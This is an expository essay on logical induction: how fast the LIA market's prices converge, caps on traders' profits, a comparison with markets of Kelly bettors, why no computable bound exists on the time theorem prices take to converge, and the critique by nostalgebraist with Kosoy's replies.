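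We may not be able to simply combine the two. Choosing the option with the highest expected reward under a logical inductor's probabilities fails because those probabilities needn't be sensible for options the agent doesn't take. Oesterheld and colleagues conjecture that an inductor whose choices include some randomness could be used to build an agent that meets their criterion, but that agent would have the inductor's running time.

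*Complexity-Theoretic Inductive Inference* (2025) constructs an efficient algorithm, under a complexity assumption, that extrapolates any sequence of symbols a randomised program can generate efficiently. Like the auction, it covers an infinite class of programs and does a simpler task than pricing logical sentences. The existing Python version of LIA is meant to explain how LIA works and is extremely slow.

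## How slowly the prices converge

A firm that admits its traders on days 10, 100, 10,000 and so on takes little computation to run, but its fifth trader joins on day 10^16 and its twentieth on day 10^524,288. Reducing the computation per day can therefore greatly delay good prices. Garrabrant and colleagues expect every logical inductor to face some trade-off between running time and speed of convergence, but they leave its size as an open question.

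### From dollars to days

In LIA, the profit of trader *k* with a budget of *b* dollars stays below 3 · 2^(*k*+*b*) dollars. A trader that earns 1 dollar a day can therefore keep doing so for almost 3 · 2^(*k*+*b*) days. With a budget of 1 dollar, that is about 17 years for trader 10 and 17,000 years for trader 20.

Garrabrant and colleagues use a more realistic trader to show that logical inductors learn patterns among theorems. Suppose a fast program writes down one provable sentence a day, and each proof arrives 100 days later. The trader buys a share when the price is below 90 cents. To limit its losses, it holds at most one share in unproved sentences at a time. It can therefore buy only one share every 100 days, and each earns at least 10 cents. If this is trader 10 with a budget of 1 dollar, it makes fewer than 61,440 such purchases. But that many purchases would take about 17,000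 years, and this bound alone does not rule out the market underpricing these theorems the whole time.

The wait is so long because the trader buys only one share at a time, even with thousands of dollars in profit. Suppose it stakes 70 per cent of its money each time instead. At 90 cents a share, each win adds 7.8 per cent, so ten wins double its money. After 10 · (*k*+*b*+2) settled bets, its money would have doubled *k*+*b*+2 times and its profit would exceed the cap. The market must therefore stop offering such bets before then. For trader 10 that means fewer than 130 bets, which take at most 36 years.

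| Trader, with a budget of 1 dollar | Cap on profit | Bets to reach the cap at 1 dollar each | Bets to pass the cap, doubling every ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6,144 dollars | 6,144 | 130 |
| 20 | 6.3 million dollars | 6.3 million | 230 |
| 100 | 8 × 10^30 dollars | 8 × 10^30 | 1,030 |
| 1,000 | 6 × 10^301 dollars | 6 × 10^301 | 10,030 |

The cap grows exponentially with *k*, but the number of bets grows only in proportion to *k*. If we weight traders by length instead of position, *k* becomes the trader's length in bits, and a 20-bit trader needs about 230 bets. With LIA's original weights and a list ordered from shortest to longest, the same trader is at about position one million and needs about ten million bets.

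### When reinvesting works

The trader has to do the reinvesting itself, because Budgeter only scales orders down, however rich the trader becomes. The cautious trader and the one that reinvests are two different programs on the list, and the second is probably longer because it has to keep track of its money. If this takes 50 extra bits, it adds 500 bets with weights by length. With weights by position, each extra bit doubles the number of bets, so 50 bits multiply it by about 10^15. The result is still far smaller than the cautious 20-bit trader's cap, which has about 316,000 digits.

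The trader also has to wait for its bets to settle. Until a proof arrives, a share in an undecided sentence is worth nothing in some plausible world, so the trader cannot safely stake that money again. In the example, the wait is 100 days. Suppose instead that the proof of day *n*'s sentence arrives on day *n*². A trader that bets on day 2 gets its money back on day 4, bets again and gets it back on day 16, then on days 256 and 65,536. The tenth bet settles on day 2^1024, or about 10^308. Spreading the money over many sentences doesn't help, because all of them take at least as long. The trader can sell a share early at a profit only if the price has risen, which means the market has already begun to correct the error.

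A trader can profit from some errors without waiting. The trader that compares φ with "not not φ" never risks a loss, so it can trade enormous amounts on its first day. Suppose this is trader 10, and for each dollar of difference between the two prices it buys 10^12 shares of the cheaper sentence and sells 10^12 of the other. If the prices differ by *d* dollars, it earns 10^12 · *d*² dollars at once. Since its total profit stays below 6,144 dollars, *d* is less than 0.008 cents on every day from day 10 on.

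### A market where everyone reinvests

Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, analyse a market in which every bettor reinvests. In each round the market sets a price for one event, the bettors trade, and the outcome settles all bets before the next round. Each bettor has its own probability for the event and follows the Kelly rule, staking the fraction of its money that maximises the expected growth rate. At a price of 50 cents, a bettor who gives the event a 90 per cent probability stakes 80 per cent of its money. If the event happens, the bettor's money grows by a factor of 1.8. If not, the bettor is left with a fifth of its money.

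The price at which purchases and sales balance is the average of the bettors' probabilities, weighted by their wealth. Money then moves from the less accurate to the more accurate bettors exactly as Bayes' law would shift probability between hypotheses. In a simulation, 100 bettors started with equal wealth and fixed, random opinions. After 15 rounds, in which the event happened ten times, bettors whose probability was near two thirds held most of the money. When the bettors staked only a fifth of the Kelly amount, wealth shifted much more slowly, and the price remained volatile.

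To measure errors, Beygelzimer and colleagues use the logarithmic loss, which is ln(1/*q*) when the market gave probability *q* to what then happened. Let *L* be the market's total loss and *L_i* that of bettor *i*, who starts with a share *w_i* of all the money. After any number of rounds and for any outcomes,

*L* ≤ *L_i* + ln(1/*w_i*).

The proof takes one line. Bettor *i*'s wealth is always *w_i* · e^(*L* − *L_i*), and it can't exceed the total, which is 1.

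For example, suppose a bettor starts with 1/1,024 of the money and always assigns 90 per cent probability to the outcome that occurs. Its log loss is 0.105 a round, while a market that stays at 50 cents has a log loss of 0.693. The gap between their total losses grows by 0.588 a round and cannot exceed ln 1,024, or 6.93, so the market can stay at 50 cents for at most 11 rounds. If the bettor starts with a share of 2^(−1000), the limit is 1,179 rounds.

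Garrabrant and colleagues don't do the same calculation for LIA, but we can if the deductive process reports one bit of a webcam image every day. Suppose trader *k* starts with 1 dollar and follows the Kelly rule, and the prices stay away from 0 and 1, where the rule would require dividing by almost zero. Then its profit is e^(*L* − *L_k*) − 1 dollars, and the cap implies that *L* − *L_k* is less than ln(3 · 2^(*k*+1) + 1). For trader 10 that is about 8.7, close to the limit for Kelly bettors. So with daily feedback, LIA learns almost as fast as a market made up entirely of Kelly bettors, provided that there is a good Kelly bettor near the top of the list of traders.

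### Why nobody can compute the waiting time for theorems

Nobody can compute in advance when the proof of a given sentence will arrive, or whether it will arrive at all. Garrabrant and colleagues show that for any logical inductor, the price of every theorem converges to 1 dollar. But because proof times are uncomputable, no computable function gives the time this convergence takes.

Suppose there were such a function *f*. For every sentence φ and every ε > 0, it computes a day *f*(φ, ε), and if φ is a theorem, its price is above 1 − ε on every later day. We could then find out whether any given sentence φ is a theorem by running two searches side by side:

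1. Search A goes through all proofs and halts when it finds a proof of φ.
2. Search B goes through all pairs of whole numbers *m* and *n*. It halts when *n* is greater than *f*(φ, 1/*m*) and the price of φ on day *n* is at most 1 − 1/*m*.

If φ is a theorem, search A halts, and search B never does, because such a price would violate the guarantee that comes with *f*. If φ is not a theorem, search A runs forever, but search B halts. This is because the axioms don't refute "not φ", and in a logical inductor the price of an unrefuted sentence never converges to 0. The price of φ therefore converges to less than 1 dollar, so for some *m* it eventually stays below 1 − 1/*m*.

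One of the two searches always halts, and we can tell from which one does whether φ is a theorem. But no program can decide this for every sentence of a consistent theory that can describe computations. For instance, if the theory proves only true statements, we could use such a program to solve Turing's halting problem by taking φ to be "this program halts". So *f* cannot be computable.

A participant in the LessWrong discussion *some criticisms of the logical induction paper* gives a version of the argument for a fixed precision. Suppose we could compute, for every sentence, a day on which its price is within 25 cents of its limit. Then we could also compute the set of sentences whose price on that day is above 50 cents. This set would contain every theorem and no refutable sentence, and logicians have proved that no computable set does that. So for any computable waiting time, even a trillion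 years or a tower of a thousand exponentials, some sentence's price is still more than 25 cents off when the time is up.

This argument applies to every computable method whose prices converge to 1 for theorems and 0 for refutable sentences, whether or not the method uses traders. Changing the weights, reordering the list or replacing the market therefore can't give the waiting time a computable bound, and neither can giving half of the firm's money to the best trader.

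No program can compute the limit prices of a logical inductor, which give every theorem probability 1. A program can only approach them, and no such program has a computable bound on its error, because the bound would make the prices computable. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) studies probabilities that do not change over time. If every true sentence of arithmetic has probability 1, no formula of arithmetic can define the probabilities, because "φ has probability 1" would then define truth, which Alfred Tarski proved impossible. If the requirement covers only provable sentences, arithmetic can define the probabilities, but like the limit prices, they are still not computable.

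Universal search has the same problem when we use it to look for a proof of φ. It takes at most a fixed multiple of the best program's running time, but no computable function of φ bounds that running time.

The result concerns single sentences and doesn't rule out learning patterns. In the example with one theorem a day and proofs that arrive 100 days later, the price is below 90 cents on about 6 million days at most, even if the trader never reinvests. But this bound doesn't limit when those days occur, so the market might price every theorem correctly for a billion years and then get the next one wrong.

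### Days without a fixed length

Days in logical induction are only positions in a sequence, so we can renumber them. Garrabrant proved that if we take a polynomial-time inductor and use its day 2^(2^*n*) as day *n* of a new sequence, even exponential-time traders cannot exploit the new sequence. We renumber the deductive process in the same way.

The proof uses padding, which lengthens the input so that a slow computation is fast relative to the input's length. Suppose an exponential-time trader exploits the prices in the new series and needs at most *c* · 2^(*n*^*c*) steps on day *n*, for some constant *c*. We build a second trader for the original series. It makes the first trader's *n*-th trade on day 2^(2^*n*) and does nothing on all other days.

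The second trader makes the same trades as the first, so it also exploits the prices. It also runs in polynomial time. On day *N* = 2^(2^*n*), it needs about *c* · 2^(*n*^*c*) steps, which is less than *N* once *n* is large, because 2^*n* grows faster than *n*^*c*. For example, if the first trader needs 2^(*n*³) steps, then on its tenth day it needs 2^1000 steps, and that day is day 2^1024 of the original series. So a polynomial-time trader exploits the original prices, which contradicts the assumption that they satisfy the criterion.

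The computation has not become faster, because each new day contains the computing time and proofs of many old ones. A claim that a market learns a pattern "within 100 days" therefore means little on its own, as does the computing time of a single day.

The renumbering also changes how long bets take to settle. When the proof of day *n*'s sentence arrives on day *n*², a bet made on day 2^(2^*n*) settles on day 2^(2^(*n*+1)), which is the next day in the new series. Trader 10's 130 bets then take 130 new days instead of 2^(2^130) old ones, but the number of settled bets is the same. The waiting time for theorems also remains uncomputable, because a computable renumbering can't turn an uncomputable bound into a computable one.

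The converse of the theorem is false. Prices can satisfy the stronger criterion on the days of the sparse series and be arbitrary on all the days in between, so the full series may not converge.

### What the critic objected to

The blogger nostalgebraist criticized the logical induction paper in a Tumblr post. After Tarn Fletcher linked to the post on a research forum, nostalgebraist defended the criticism there as IAFF User 240. The central claim was that the criterion is too weak to single out algorithms that do well in any finite time. It determines whether a trader can make unlimited profit, but not how quickly the market "plugs the hole" that the trader exploits.

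The second objection is that convergence happens trader by trader, or pointwise. Suppose each trader enforces one good property of the prices, and the *k*-th property holds from day 2^*k* on. Then every property holds eventually, but only nine hold on day 1,000, and they never all hold on the same day. The criterion alone doesn't even give a schedule like 2^*k*. If we know only that a market satisfies it, we can't say that any particular property holds on day 1,000, because the relevant trader may not have joined yet.

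Nostalgebraist illustrates this with two ways to find a number where a function is zero. Newton's method follows the slope of the function and usually gets close to the answer in a few steps. The other method tests all fractions one at a time in an arbitrary order. It also gets as close as we like eventually, but it is a poor method. The paper's guarantees are compatible with both kinds of method. The post also compares LIA to a bot that writes by generating every possible string of characters in an arbitrary order.

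Vanessa Kosoy, whose bound on profits resembles the cap for LIA, replied that half of theoretical computer science consists of results about the limit. Kosoy regards logical induction as an existence proof, showing that some method achieves certain goals, and compares it with the theory of machine learning, which guarantees that the neural network that best fits a large enough dataset will also do well on new data. Finding the best fit is intractable in general, so people use gradient descent, which improves the fit in small steps and works well for reasons nobody fully understands. Kosoy expects logical induction to have efficient counterparts too, for large natural classes of problems.

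### Mistakes instead of dates

Kosoy conceded that the criterion is too weak by itself but pointed to the bound on mistakes. The calculations above support this point for LIA, where trader 10 wins fewer than 130 bets if it doubles its money every ten. But the critic is right that the criterion alone is too weak, because it sets no dollar limit and so implies no such limit on wins.

LIA limits each trader's gains by an amount that depends on the trader, and another participant argued that we can't hope for a stronger guarantee. Suppose that exactly one of 1,000 sentences is true, and that the market can't tell them apart and prices each at a tenth of a cent. Some trader has the true one stored in its program and can multiply its money by 1,000. The same argument works with a million sentences, and new sets of such sentences keep coming, so after any given day some trader can still make large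 gains.

Kosoy made the same point about learning in general. If two hypotheses make the same predictions for a million days, no method can tell them apart sooner. *When Is Inductive Inference Possible?* (2024) gives a precise version. For some classes of hypotheses, a learner can keep its mistakes within a single limit, whichever hypothesis in the class is true. Learning is possible exactly when the hypotheses under consideration form a countable union of such classes, meaning that the classes can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each class may have a different limit. For example, a learner can predict by weighted vote and, after each observation, drop every hypothesis that was wrong. Each mistake removes at least half of the remaining weight, so if the true hypothesis started with 2^(−20) of the total weight, the learner makes at most 20 mistakes, though the last may come at any time.

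Garrabrant's renumbering is another reason to count mistakes instead of days, because it can change the date of a mistake without changing the number of settled bets.

### Does a better order answer the critic?

Kosoy responded to the comparison with the bot by proposing to weight traders by length, as Solomonoff's theory of prediction weights hypotheses. For a 20-bit trader, this reduces the number of bets from about ten million to 230.

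Nostalgebraist was interested in such orders but replied that the order, rather than the criterion, would then explain why the algorithm works. This is hard to dispute, because a market can satisfy the criterion with any order of the list, so the criterion can't account for the difference between ten million bets and 230. A better order also can't put a computable bound on the waiting time for theorems, because none exists under any weights, and it doesn't make proofs arrive sooner.

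The critic also proposed a thought experiment in which LIA stops admitting new traders after some unimaginably large number. This would destroy the paper's guarantees, which need the infinite list, but no price would change within anyone's lifetime. Kosoy answered that the guarantee still holds for the traders that made it onto the list. The caps on their profits also stay the same, because the derivation only needs the other traders' losses to be limited. So the prices a person could observe depend on which traders come early and how the firm combines them, not on the rest of the infinite list.

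### Solomonoff induction as a precedent

Several replies compared logical induction with Solomonoff's theory, as Garrabrant and colleagues do. The two are similar in that Solomonoff's predictor, much like the market of Kelly bettors, does as well as any computable predictor up to a constant amount of error. But Solomonoff's predictor sees each bit right after predicting it, whereas a logical inductor may have to wait for a proof beyond any computable bound.

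The participant who gave the argument about 25 cents considered this a much more serious defect than slowness. An algorithm that takes *n*^12 steps is encouraging because people often manage to improve such algorithms, but logical induction has no computable waiting time to improve. The participant compared it to a randomised method that is right only slightly more often than a coin toss. Each run is quick, and a majority vote over enough runs is reliable, but an advantage of 2^(−50) requires around 2^100 runs. Similarly, a faster version of logical induction might finish each day quickly and still never get through enough days.

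Kosoy replied that the main attraction was forecasting, not the application to logic. Nostalgebraist thought the weakness was, if anything, more significant in forecasting. For LIA, the calculations support Kosoy's view, because in forecasting the outcomes arrive and settle the bets. With one webcam bit a day, trader 10's limit of 8.7 on the market's extra loss applies from the trader's first day of trading. We have no comparable figure for a single unproved sentence such as Goldbach's conjecture, and there the participant's objection stands.
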